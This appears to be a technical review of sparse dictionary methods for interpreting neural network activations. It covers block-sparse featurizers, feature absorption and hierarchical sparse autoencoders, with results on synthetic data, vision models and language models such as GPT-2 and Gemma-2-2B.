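Exact minimisation with the count penalty is intractable, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations, called *block-sparse featurizers* (BSFs). Dalili and Mahdavi's method, the *subspace-aware sparse autoencoder* (SASA), resembles the first. In all four methods, the decoder sums the active blocks' contributions, and training minimises the reconstruction error plus any penalty.

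| Method | Encoder | Which blocks stay active | Further constraint or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BSF | Free linear map | The $k$ longest | Limit on the size of decoder blocks |
| Grassmannian BSF | The decoder in reverse, times one learned scale | The $k$ longest | Perpendicular unit directions within a block |
| Group Lasso BSF | Free linear map | Those that survive the group shrinkage step | Sum of block lengths |
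| SASA | Free linear map | The $s$ longest | Sum of singular values |

The Grassmannian version is named after the space whose points are subspaces. Its directions drift during training, so the algorithm makes them perpendicular again every 20 steps. The Group Lasso version learns a separate threshold for each block, so the number of active blocks varies between activations. To control that number, training applies the penalty only when more blocks are active than a chosen target.

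None of the three BSFs uses a ReLU, which would confine each block to one corner of its subspace and cut off most of a ring. To interpret a trained BSF, Fel and colleagues first rotate each block's arbitrary axes to align with its main directions of variation. They then treat the block's length as the strength of the concept and the position within the block as the variety of the concept, such as a particular month.

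SASA's additional penalty addresses the choice of block size. If $E_g$ is the part of the encoder that computes block $g$, the matrix $D_gE_g$ maps an activation directly to the block's contribution. Its singular values measure how strongly it responds along each independent direction. The penalty

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{dim}}\sum_g \lVert D_gE_g\rVert_*$$

adds them up (the *nuclear norm*), so it acts like a lasso on the dimensions of a block and should shrink those that a concept doesn't need. In a test with known concepts and blocks of ten directions, it cut the effective number of dimensions from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional concepts and from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones. So the blocks adapted in the right direction, but a concept that needed one dimension still occupied about four.

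Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that, when a single concept is spread evenly over a sphere and one block is active, every optimal SASA puts the whole concept in one block, provided the rank penalty isn't too strong. The proof doesn't extend to activations that contain several concepts, where the encoder also has to pick out the right blocks.

### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues tested the BSFs on artificial activations built to fit their model. They placed 128 concepts in a 128-dimensional space. Half the concepts were straight lines, and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation summed the contributions of four concepts. They matched each concept to the block whose activity best predicted whether it was present, then measured how much of the variance in the concept's contribution that block explained ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect).

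The three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A method given the true subspaces scored 0.99, and an SAE that keeps its $k$ strongest latents scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many latents for each concept as the concept had dimensions.

Two rival methods with multi-dimensional units scored 0.71 and 0.38. The first method's score rose to 0.85 when the researchers removed its rectifier and selected whole blocks by length. The second method assigns each activation to one region instead of a sum of several, and its score rose to 0.88 when they added up its subspaces. These results suggest that block selection and addition matter more than the other details of a BSF. But the data were built to satisfy the BSF's assumptions, and each method's reported score came from the best of several settings.

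In an August 2026 re-examination, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram found more problems with the same kind of data. They trained Grassmannian BSFs with 256 three-dimensional blocks, four of them active at a time. They also made a second dataset in which certain concepts tend to occur together.

| Method | Mean $R^2$, independent concepts | Mean $R^2$, correlated concepts |
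|---|---|---|
| SAE, raw latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped after training | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Comparing the BSF with grouped SAE latents is more informative than comparing it with single latents, because a single direction can explain at most half the variance of an evenly filled circle. When concepts are independent, grouping an SAE's latents by their activity recovers much of what the BSF finds. When concepts are correlated, this grouping works less well because latents of different concepts look as if they belong together, and the BSF's advantage grows.

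The BSF's score of 0.77 is well below the earlier 0.93 to 0.97, perhaps because Jerpelea and Ananthram used a fixed setting. Accuracy was lost mainly because blocks split concepts too. Across ten training runs that differed only in the random seed, lines, spheres, helices and tori each almost always ended up in a single block, while other shapes were split in only some runs. Every concept had a block to itself in at least one run, so every shape was possible to recover.

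Concepts split differently among blocks than among latents. A concept split among blocks nearly always divides between exactly two, which hold roughly perpendicular parts of the whole shape instead of different regions of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks begin to specialise in the concept at about the same time, and their subspaces move closer together, to about twice the overlap expected by chance. The subspaces then move apart until they are almost perpendicular. The researchers guess that each block learns most from the activations on which it is active, which reinforces the differences between the two, but they say they don't fully understand the process.

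Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 didn't help. Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse, and with eight active blocks instead of four, every concept split. The limit on active blocks is probably the only thing that discourages splitting, and it no longer does so when there are blocks to spare. This is a serious problem in practice, since nobody knows how many concepts a real activation contains, and the number surely varies between tokens.

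### Tournament Top-K and mixed block sizes

Jerpelea and Ananthram's repair, *Tournament Top-K*, changes how the BSF selects its $k$ blocks. It works as follows:

1. Consider the blocks from longest to shortest, and accept the first.
2. Skip any later block whose subspace overlaps an accepted block by more than 0.1, and record a win for the accepted one.
3. If the overlap of a pair ever exceeds 0.5, the block with more wins excludes the other permanently.
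4. Stop when $k$ blocks have been accepted.

If two blocks share a concept, step 2 prevents them from being active together. Each block then has to reconstruct the whole concept whenever it is the active one, which pushes their subspaces together until step 3 removes one of the blocks. If the blocks represent different concepts, they drift apart. Early decisions have to be reversible because many of the pairs that overlap at that stage are still moving toward different concepts. The competition between blocks also starts only after about 16 passes through the data. On the correlated dataset, the share of manifolds that the BSF recovered well rose from 77% to 90%.

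A block can also be too large for its concept. Jerpelea and Ananthram found single blocks that represented up to three one-dimensional concepts. They tried a mixture of 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks, hoping that training would match block sizes to concepts, but all four of their selection rules failed. Choosing the longest blocks favoured the three-dimensional ones, and correcting lengths for block size favoured the one-dimensional ones. The other two rules were a penalty per dimension and a learned threshold with a penalty on the number of active units.

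The right assignment of concepts to blocks would have had a lower loss than equal blocks, so the objective did not cause the failure. But once a concept has settled in a block, moving it to another raises the loss for a long time, so gradient descent doesn't move it. The derivation of the penalty covers only which coordinates are best for a given dictionary, not whether training will find a good dictionary.

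### Blocks in vision models

For real networks, lower reconstruction error can't show that blocks are better units, because the error always falls as blocks get larger. Fel and colleagues instead measured an activation's *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit it to a given accuracy. This includes the bits that specify which blocks are active, their coordinates, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

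Blocks save bits mainly in specifying which units are active. Specifying 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, specifying the 24 active directions separately out of 12,288 takes about 247 bits.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on the last layer of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images. They allowed an error of 20% of the variance, having found that errors of this size barely affect image classification. For the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest description. The result was less clear for the Vanilla version, where the best block size ranged from one to three. A block of one is an ordinary single direction, so in some settings grouping directions into blocks did not shorten the description. The researchers consider the direction of the effect more reliable than any exact block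 size, because the description length changes little near its minimum.

They also estimated how many dimensions a block uses when it has more than it needs. One measure, the stable rank, is 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and equals the block size when the variation is spread evenly across the block. Its average levelled off between two and four, even for blocks of 16 directions. They conclude that visual concepts are about three-dimensional on average, perhaps because images show a three-dimensional world.

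That number depends on the measure. The *effective rank*, which gives more weight to weak directions, was roughly ten for the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions with 16 directions per block, or about two-thirds of the block size. A block that merged several concepts would also appear multi-dimensional, and a concept split across blocks would appear to have too few dimensions. There is good evidence that blocks in DINOv3 vary along more than one direction, but weaker evidence that a typical concept has three dimensions.

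The most detailed case comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers had found neurons in it that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, and SAE latents that respond to the orientations in between. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with blocks of 16 directions and found one block that was active for curves of every orientation.

The block's response to a synthetic curve rotated through 360° splits into components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second component is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation, which would explain why some of the known neurons respond to both.

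Any periodic response can be split in this way, so these components might have come from noise or from the BSF. To check, the researchers kept the once-per-turn part of the network's response, replaced the rest with equally strong noise, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third components then each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance. The network's original response had even more of both components than the block did, so they come from the network.

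Another experiment used twelve computer-rendered objects, including a rabbit and a teapot, lit by a moving virtual sun. For all twelve objects, the length of one block followed the brightness of the scene at every height of the sun, and another block followed the shadows. This suggests that a block can represent lighting separately from the object. However, the researchers found these blocks by searching for the ones that varied most with the lighting, so some of the match is due to that search.

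Blocks can also help compare two models. A *crosscoder* encodes the activations of both models as a single list of strengths, then decodes the list separately for each. Jerpelea and Ananthram built a version with blocks and found that, unlike a single latent, one block could hold a concept that only the first model had and a different concept that only the second had, because each decoder used different coordinates of the block. Reserving some blocks for each model made this much rarer on artificial data. When they trained the crosscoder on DINOv3 and CLIP (a vision model trained on captioned images), it recovered 82% of the blocks in a separate BSF for DINOv3, but only 53% of the blocks in one for CLIP.

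### Absorption and reconstruction in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks may not suit the way language models represent concepts. SASA's results test this and are mixed. Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three kinds of SAE on the small language model GPT-2. Each dictionary had 24,576 directions, with about 120 active per token, and was trained on 300 million tokens of text. SASA arranged its directions in 4,096 blocks of six.

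They mainly measured *feature absorption*, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a latent for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because a latent for snakes already contains that information. The benchmark first finds the direction that best indicates a given first letter and the latents that best detect it. *Mean absorption* then measures how much of the letter's representation comes from other latents when the main ones don't fully account for it. The researchers added a second test on ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours.

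| Active directions | First letter, SASA | First letter, best SAE | Families, SASA | Families, best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 9.1% | 5.5% | 32.0% |
| 120 | 11.3% | 21.7% | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| 240 | 21.5% | 23.1% | 45.7% | 54.3% |

SASA's advantage is much larger and more consistent for families than for first letters. Across three dictionary sizes and these three budgets, it had the lowest family absorption in all nine settings, but the lowest first-letter absorption in only four. This is probably partly because the family test treats a whole SASA block as one unit, so it can't detect absorption between directions in the same block, while the first-letter test scores every direction separately.

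The family result is still informative, because a block's coordinates also indicate which member of the family is present. A simple classifier identified the weekday, country or other member correctly 86.2% of the time when given the coordinates of one block of six directions, compared with 68.9% when given up to six latents from the best SAE.

Despite these gains, SASA reconstructed activations less accurately than the SAEs. It recovered 98.7% of GPT-2's loss, compared with 99.6% or 99.7% for the SAEs, so its shortfall was three to four times as large. Written descriptions also predicted the activity of SASA's blocks a little less well than that of single latents (83.2% against 86.3% to 88.4%). This is understandable if a block responds to several related things, as did one that responded to days, months, years and seasons.

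On Mistral-7B, SASA had a mean first-letter absorption of 25.9%, compared with 66.1% for a published SAE, and recovered slightly more of the loss (95.1% against 94.1%). However, the SAE had 285 active latents per token, while SASA had 80 active directions. On GPT-2, absorption was higher for every method at 240 active directions than at 60, so the SAE's larger number of active latents may explain part of the gap in absorption.

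### Penalties over image regions

The groups can also contain places in the input instead of directions in the dictionary. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes both images and text. In ordinary SAEs, a latent that seems to represent a park bench may also be active on patches of grass. To discourage this, they grouped each image's patches into regions based on how much the patches attend to one another and how close together they are.

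Both penalties use a vector for each latent and region that records which patches in the region the latent is active on. The group penalty sums the lengths of these vectors, and the exclusive penalty squares each latent's total length over all regions. If a latent is active on four patches of one region, the length is 2, so the group penalty is 2 and the exclusive penalty is 4. If the four patches are in four different regions, the penalties are 4 and 16. Both penalties favour latents that stay within one region, and the exclusive penalty does so more strongly.

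At one middle layer, the average overlap between a latent's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The SAE used about 180 to 215 latents per token instead of 256 and still explained over 99% of the variance. But the regions in this test came from the same clustering procedure as those in the penalty, so the result mainly shows that training reduced the penalty.

A test of the separate penalties casts doubt on the combination:

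| Penalties | Overlap with regions | Agreement between patches in a region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive penalty reduces agreement within regions, and the group penalty restores some of it. Agreement between neighbouring patches is still lower with both penalties than with neither.

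Liao and colleagues also report that, among latents that respond to both images and text, the penalties raised the share with consistent meanings across the two. This share rose at all four layers they tested, for instance from 32.2% to 34.8% at layer 15. But the penalties also reduced the share of latents that respond to both, from 68.1% to 40.4% at layer 15. As a fraction of all interpretable latents, consistent ones fell at three of the four layers, including from about 22% to 14% at layer 15.

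*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) combines the two ideas by using objects in images to guide the training of blocks. In a comparison of four methods with 75 blocks each, GGF's blocks responded most coherently to specific things, such as baseball gloves, across different images.

### Interventions on blocks

The results on reconstruction, description length and absorption concern how well a dictionary describes activations, and the curve and lighting experiments show which inputs a block responds to. Only ablation and steering test whether later layers use the block.

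Dalili and Mahdavi did both for months and weekdays in Mistral-7B. Their prompts contained a sentence such as "The class meets on Monday", followed by the same sentence without its last word. They chose the block that best detected weekday names and removed its eight-dimensional subspace from the activation at "Monday". The probability that the model would complete the second sentence with a weekday fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. For months, it fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect, and removing other date-related blocks had little effect.

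They also replaced the weekday or month with an unrelated noun and added the block's typical contribution at that position. Adding twice the typical contribution raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%, and that of a weekday from 5.0% to 80.1%. Vectors of equal size from other blocks, or in random directions, never raised either probability above about 11%.

This is the strongest causal evidence for blocks so far, because the controls rule out the size of the change as an explanation. However, roughly half the original probability remained after the removal, so the model had other ways to obtain the answer. The experiment measured the total probability of all weekdays or months, so it shows that these blocks affect whether the model names a weekday or month, but doesn't test whether they affect which one. It also had no ordinary SAE for comparison, so it doesn't show that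 blocks explain the answer better than a set of latents would.

Fel and colleagues tested variation within a concept by steering the image generator SDXL. They asked for a picture of a pretzel, set the pretzel block to different points that real activations had occupied, and obtained pretzels with different twists. Similar experiments varied the brim of a hat and the milk pattern on a cup of coffee. When a block's activations form a ring, using only points that the network produces avoids the empty middle. However, the evidence consists of example pictures, with no quantitative comparison against steering by single latents.

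Jerpelea and Ananthram removed and inserted blocks in DINOv3 and CLIP, using labelled photographs. The blocks affected the concepts they appeared to represent, but most concepts were spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few at once to see the effect. An attribution to a single block can therefore understate a concept's role in the output, just as an attribution to a single latent can. Tournament Top-K reduces this problem on artificial data, but there seem to be no published tests of whether it also lets researchers see the effect in a real network by removing fewer blocks.

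## Dictionaries arranged in a hierarchy

A block groups the directions of a single concept. Separate concepts can also depend on one another, as "dog" depends on "animal", and feature absorption occurs in such pairs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this error in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Suppose a network represents "animal" by the direction $f_1$ and "dog" by $f_2$, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Leaving aside everything else in the text, a token about a cat has the activation $f_1$. A token about a dog has $f_1 + f_2$, since a dog is also an animal. An SAE with two latents can represent these activations in many ways. Chanin and colleagues describe a family of them, with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

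| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Dog | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On a cat token, the strengths of the two latents are 1 and 0. On a dog token they are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the decoder produces

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

which is exactly right for every $\delta$. At $\delta = 0$ each latent matches its concept. At $\delta = 1$ the dog latent also contains the animal direction, and the animal latent is off whenever the animal is a dog.

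The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so only the penalty distinguishes between them. If a share $p_d$ of tokens are about dogs and a share $p_o$ about other animals, the average sum of strengths is

$$p_d\,(2-\delta) + p_o .$$

With 5% dogs and 20% other animals, the average total strength falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Any positive penalty on strengths therefore favours full absorption. This calculation assumes that the dog latent's decoder direction can grow to a length of $\sqrt2$. If training fixes the length at 1, the dog latent's strength becomes $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ and the average falls only to 0.27, but absorption still lowers the penalty. Absorption also helps an SAE that keeps only the $k$ strongest latents, because it frees a place for another concept.

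The result can easily mislead an investigator. The animal latent is active on cats, horses and fish, so "animal" looks like the right label. If the investigator then uses it to check whether the animal concept was active when the model wrote about a dog, the latent is zero, even though the activation contained $f_1$ at full strength. Ablating the animal latent would change nothing, and an attribution method would assign the whole effect to the dog latent. A latent for deception might likewise stay off for the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

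SAEs trained on artificial data make this error. With four perpendicular concepts that occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When Chanin and colleagues made one concept occur only alongside a more general one, the general concept's latent switched off whenever the specific concept was present. Less regular data led to partial absorption. When the general concept varied in strength, its latent had an activation of 0.22 instead of 1 when the specific concept was present. When the specific concept occurred alone 5% of the time, the activation was 0.67.

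### What the tree norm would do

Chanin and colleagues suggest the group lasso and hierarchical sparse coding as possible remedies. The classical tree norm penalises each latent together with its descendants, and its effect on the animal and dog latents is easy to calculate. Let "dog" be the child of "animal", with decoder directions of length 1 and both weights equal to 1. For an exact reconstruction of a dog token, the penalties are:

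| Penalty | No absorption | Partial ($\delta = 0.3$) | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of strengths | 2.00 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| Tree norm, using lengths | 2.41 | 2.30 | 2.83 |
| Tree norm, using largest entries | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.83 |

Full absorption no longer lowers the penalty under either tree norm, because the dog latent's strength counts in both its own group and the animal group. A little absorption still lowers the penalty when the norm uses lengths, where the best $\delta$ is about 0.3, but the best $\delta$ is zero when the norm uses largest entries.

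The tree norm requires specifying in advance which latent is the parent of which. Existing SAE designs instead learn a tree during training or impose only an order on the latents.

| Design | What determines the order | Can a specific latent be active without its general one? |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Fixed position in the dictionary | Yes |
| Multi-budget training | Strength on each input | Yes |
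| Hierarchical SAE | A sub-dictionary under each latent | No |
| Tree SAE | A parent assigned to each latent | No |
| Matching pursuit SAE | Order of selection on each input | Yes |

### Measuring absorption in a language model

The test case in real networks is again the first letter of a word. Chanin and colleagues examined published SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B and found a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It detected these words with an F1 score of 0.81 (the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a detector's activations that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases it catches). But it was inactive for "short", a word the model can spell, and a latent for "short" was active instead.

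The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating what was left had no significant effect.

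To measure how common this is, they trained a *linear probe* for each letter, a simple classifier that detects the letter from the activation. The *absorption rate* is the share of the probe's correct detections where all the letter's main latents are off and a single other latent, aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest ablation effect. This rate probably underestimates the problem, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the concept together. They still found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

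### Matryoshka SAEs

Larger dictionaries can represent more concepts, so it is awkward that they also absorb more. *Matryoshka SAEs*, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, address this by nesting small dictionaries inside large ones, like Russian dolls. Let $\hat a_m$ be the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. Training minimises

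$$\mathcal L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal M} \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal M$ is a list of sizes ending with the full dictionary, and the last term again prevents permanently inactive latents. Every prefix has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents.

In the animal and dog example, suppose the first prefix has room for one latent. If that latent is "animal", the prefix reconstructs cats perfectly and misses only $f_2$ on dogs, for an average squared error of 0.05. If it is the combined dog latent, the prefix misses every other animal and the error is 0.20. The general concept therefore comes first. (A direction tilted about 13° from "animal" towards "dog" would do slightly better still, a case of *feature hedging*, the mixing of correlated concepts in a small dictionary.)

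Nesting also makes absorption increase the reconstruction error. On a dog token, the first prefix has an error of $1 + \delta^2$, which rises from 1 with no absorption to 2 with full absorption. If each prefix also has a penalty of $\lambda$ on its strengths, the loss on that token is $1 + \delta^2 + \lambda(3 - 2\delta)$, ignoring the shrinkage that the penalty causes. This is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$ for any $\lambda$ up to 1, so a weak penalty leaves only slight absorption, where an ordinary SAE would absorb fully. However, this requires a prefix boundary between the two latents. If they enter at the same prefix, every prefix contains both or neither, and absorption lowers the loss as before.

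Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B with five prefixes, the smallest containing 2,048 latents. They compared it with BatchTopK, an ordinary SAE that keeps the strongest latents across a batch of tokens. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
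| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell very sharply, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. With more active latents, the language model's loss was about the same for both reconstructions. Automated interpretability ratings were similar. Matryoshka latents were better at isolating single concepts, for example when the researchers removed the association between gender and profession from a biased classifier. Matryoshka training took about 50% longer.

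Using more prefixes reduced absorption but worsened reconstruction, as measured by the language model's loss. Three prefixes gave a better reconstruction than five but more absorption. Ten gave slightly less absorption than five but a much worse reconstruction and lower interpretability ratings. On small models trained only on chess or Othello, where the true board features are known, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did somewhat worse when many latents were active.

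The Matryoshka loss does not link individual specific latents to individual general ones. Its closest classical counterpart is a tree norm on a single chain of groups, which allows a later group to be active only if all the earlier ones are. Matryoshka training encourages general latents to come early, but it allows a later latent to be active without any earlier ones.

### Training across several sparsity budgets

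A user may want a short explanation with 32 latents for one purpose and a fuller one with 128 for another, which ordinarily takes two SAEs. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, train one for every budget up to $K$ by minimising

$$\frac1K \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert a - \hat a_{(j)} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat a_{(j)}$ uses only the $j$ strongest latents for the activation in question. They call the method HierarchicalTopK, but its hierarchy consists of nested budgets. A latent's rank depends on its strength and changes from one token to the next, so the method has no fixed order of general and specific latents, and no counterpart to the tree norm's parents.

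On Gemma-2-2B, one such SAE with $K = 128$ reconstructed activations at least as well as separate SAEs trained for 32, 64 and 128 active latents. Its interpretability score was almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, whereas ordinary SAEs became less interpretable as they used more. The extra losses barely increased training time, and computing only every eighth one worked equally well.

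Balagansky and colleagues did not measure absorption, but the animal and dog example suggests that their loss could encourage it. With separate latents, the error on a dog token is 1 for a budget of one and zero for a budget of two. With full absorption, the error is zero for both budgets. Training an SAE only for a budget of two would therefore not favour either solution in this example, but averaging the error over both budgets favours absorption. High interpretability scores don't rule this out, because an absorbed latent can look interpretable on most of its examples.

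### Sub-dictionaries under parent latents

The *hierarchical SAE* makes the dependence a hard rule. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small dictionary to every latent of an ordinary SAE and run it only when that latent is active. The reconstruction is

$$\hat a = \sum_{j \in T}\Big( z_j d_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j a)\Big).$$

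Here $T$ contains the strongest top-level latents, 32 in the experiments. For each of these, $V_j$ maps the activation to a space of four or eight dimensions, and $\mathrm{SAE}_j$ picks one of 16 or 64 *sublatents* there. $U_j$ then maps the result back. The loss is

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,\lVert a - \hat a_{\mathrm{top}} \rVert_2^2$$

plus two small penalties, one on strengths and one on overlap between top-level latents. The second term asks the top-level latents to reconstruct the activation alone, as a Matryoshka prefix does, but with a tenth of the weight.

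The design follows earlier work by Park and colleagues, who found that language models represent "corgi" roughly as the "dog" vector plus a vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The distinguishing vectors for different breeds lie in the same small subspace. In the trained dictionary, one latent responded to marriage in general and had sublatents for weddings, engagement and divorce.

Like the classical tree norm, the hierarchical SAE never has an active child under an inactive parent. Unlike that norm, it keeps only one sublatent per parent, so siblings compete. But as with exclusive sparsity, a member of a group may be selected even if none is relevant. When Muchane and colleagues applied the method to the vectors for single words in Gemma-2-2B's output layer, most of the chosen sublatents were only weakly active, so readers of such an explanation need to check how strongly each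 listed sublatent is active.

The hierarchical SAE reconstructed Gemma-2-2B activations better than an ordinary SAE with the same number of top-level latents. It also had less absorption on the first-letter test, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. Its better reconstruction is partly due to extra capacity, because it can activate up to 32 sublatents in addition to the 32 latents that both methods use.

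The researchers' most distinctive test was for latents that duplicate a concept in different languages. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents at the last token. English passages and their French translations shared an average of 3.1 of the eight in the ordinary SAE and 3.8 in the hierarchical SAE. Across all six pairs of languages, the hierarchical SAE had 14% to 20% fewer unshared latents. This is a moderate improvement, and more than half of the eight still differed between English and each of the other languages.

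### Tree SAE

A hierarchical SAE has two levels, and each sublatent belongs permanently to one parent. The *Tree SAE* of Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, allows more levels and revises the tree during training. If latent $i$ has the parent $\mathrm{pa}(i)$, its final strength is

$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z^*_{\mathrm{pa}(i)} > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

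and latents directly under the root are always free to activate. The loss resembles a Matryoshka SAE's, with levels of the tree as the prefixes. With $\hat a_t$ as the contribution of level $t$, it is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\lVert a - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat a_t \Big\rVert_2^2$$

plus a term against inactive latents.

Both parts are necessary. Like the tree norm, the gate requires only that the parent's strength be above zero, so almost complete absorption would still satisfy it. The first level's reconstruction error discourages this. The gate also covers only pairs that the tree links, so if "dog" sits under a latent other than "animal", it can still absorb "animal".

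A badly placed child may never activate, so every few thousand steps the algorithm moves children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. For each parent, it adds up the reconstruction error on the tokens where that parent is active, then distributes the children so that the smallest error per child is as large as possible. For example, if two parents have totals of 12 and 5 and there are four children, the first parent gets three and the second gets one. In one experiment, moving inactive children reduced the share of inactive latents at the third level from 8% to almost zero. Cao and colleagues still list inactive latents as a weakness of the design, and halfway through training they move any remaining ones to the root.

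Experiments on the small language model GPT-2 compared four-level and two-level Tree SAEs with other designs, using 24,576 latents with 32 to 80 active at a time. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and were about as interpretable. They reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka SAEs and ordinary ones. Latents with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to divide the parent into distinct cases.

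Zeros in the Tree SAE follow the same rule as zeros under the tree norm, but the Tree SAE limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their strengths. For instance, a two-level tree with 32 active latents has 26 in the first level and six in the second.

### Matching pursuit SAEs

A *matching pursuit SAE* selects latents one after another. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, adapted the procedure from a classical algorithm. It starts with the residual $r_0 = a$ and repeats two steps:

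$$i_t = \arg\max_i\; d_i^\top r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{i_t}^\top r_t)\,d_{i_t}.$$

At each step, the method finds the direction that best matches the residual, which is what remains of the activation, and subtracts that direction's contribution. The loss is the squared length of the final residual. If the directions have length 1, each new residual is perpendicular to the direction just removed, and another step never increases the error. A user can therefore choose the number of latents after training.

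Costa and colleagues expect matching pursuit to suit hierarchies in which parents and children have perpendicular directions while siblings overlap. They tested it on 20 artificial concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but wrongly made siblings point away from one another. Only matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the overlap between siblings, at least until the overlap became large. On four vision models, matching pursuit also explained more variance than the other designs with the same number of active latents.

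But the procedure doesn't assign parents to directions, and it neither enforces nor penalises a tree. It also favours absorption when the number of steps is limited. A dog token takes two steps with directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, but only one if the dictionary instead contains $f_1$ and the combined direction $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$. On GPT-2, Cao and colleagues found that matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of the designs they compared, but more absorption and splitting than even an ordinary SAE. Costa and colleagues didn't propose the method as a generally better SAE, and they warn that its assumptions may not fit concepts without this kind of hierarchy.

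### A common test with known concepts

The results so far come from different models, layers and sparsity levels. SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark built by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, allows a comparison under the same conditions. Its activations have 768 dimensions and contain 16,384 known concepts. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees with three levels below the root and four children per parent. A child can be active only when its parent is, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's. Siblings are never active together. Random correlations also link the concepts. Some concepts are common but most are rare, and on average 34 are active at once.

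Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of concepts, because they assumed that a real network also has more concepts than any dictionary has latents. They trained five SAE designs with 15 to 45 active latents, using five random seeds per setting. They measured how much variance each SAE explained, how closely its directions matched the true ones, and how well each latent detected its best-matching concept.

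Matryoshka SAEs had the best directions and the best detection, with a peak F1 score of about 0.88, despite explaining relatively little variance. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but did poorly on both measures of concept recovery. BatchTopK and JumpReLU (which learns an activation threshold for each latent) had similar results, between these two.

If its errors were evenly balanced, a latent with an F1 of 0.88 would miss 12% of its concept's occurrences, and 12% of its activations would be false alarms. Linear probes, which learn from the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. A simple classifier can therefore read this information from the activations, but no SAE extracts all of it without labels. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision.

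An experiment that varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 explains the matching pursuit result. The concepts stayed the same, so changing the number of dimensions changed how much their true directions overlapped. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, as expected, but matching pursuit explained more, even as its directions and detection got worse. Its step-by-step selection can reduce the error by using accidental overlaps between directions, without finding the concepts that produced the activation. Ranking the designs by reconstruction would have put them in almost the wrong order.

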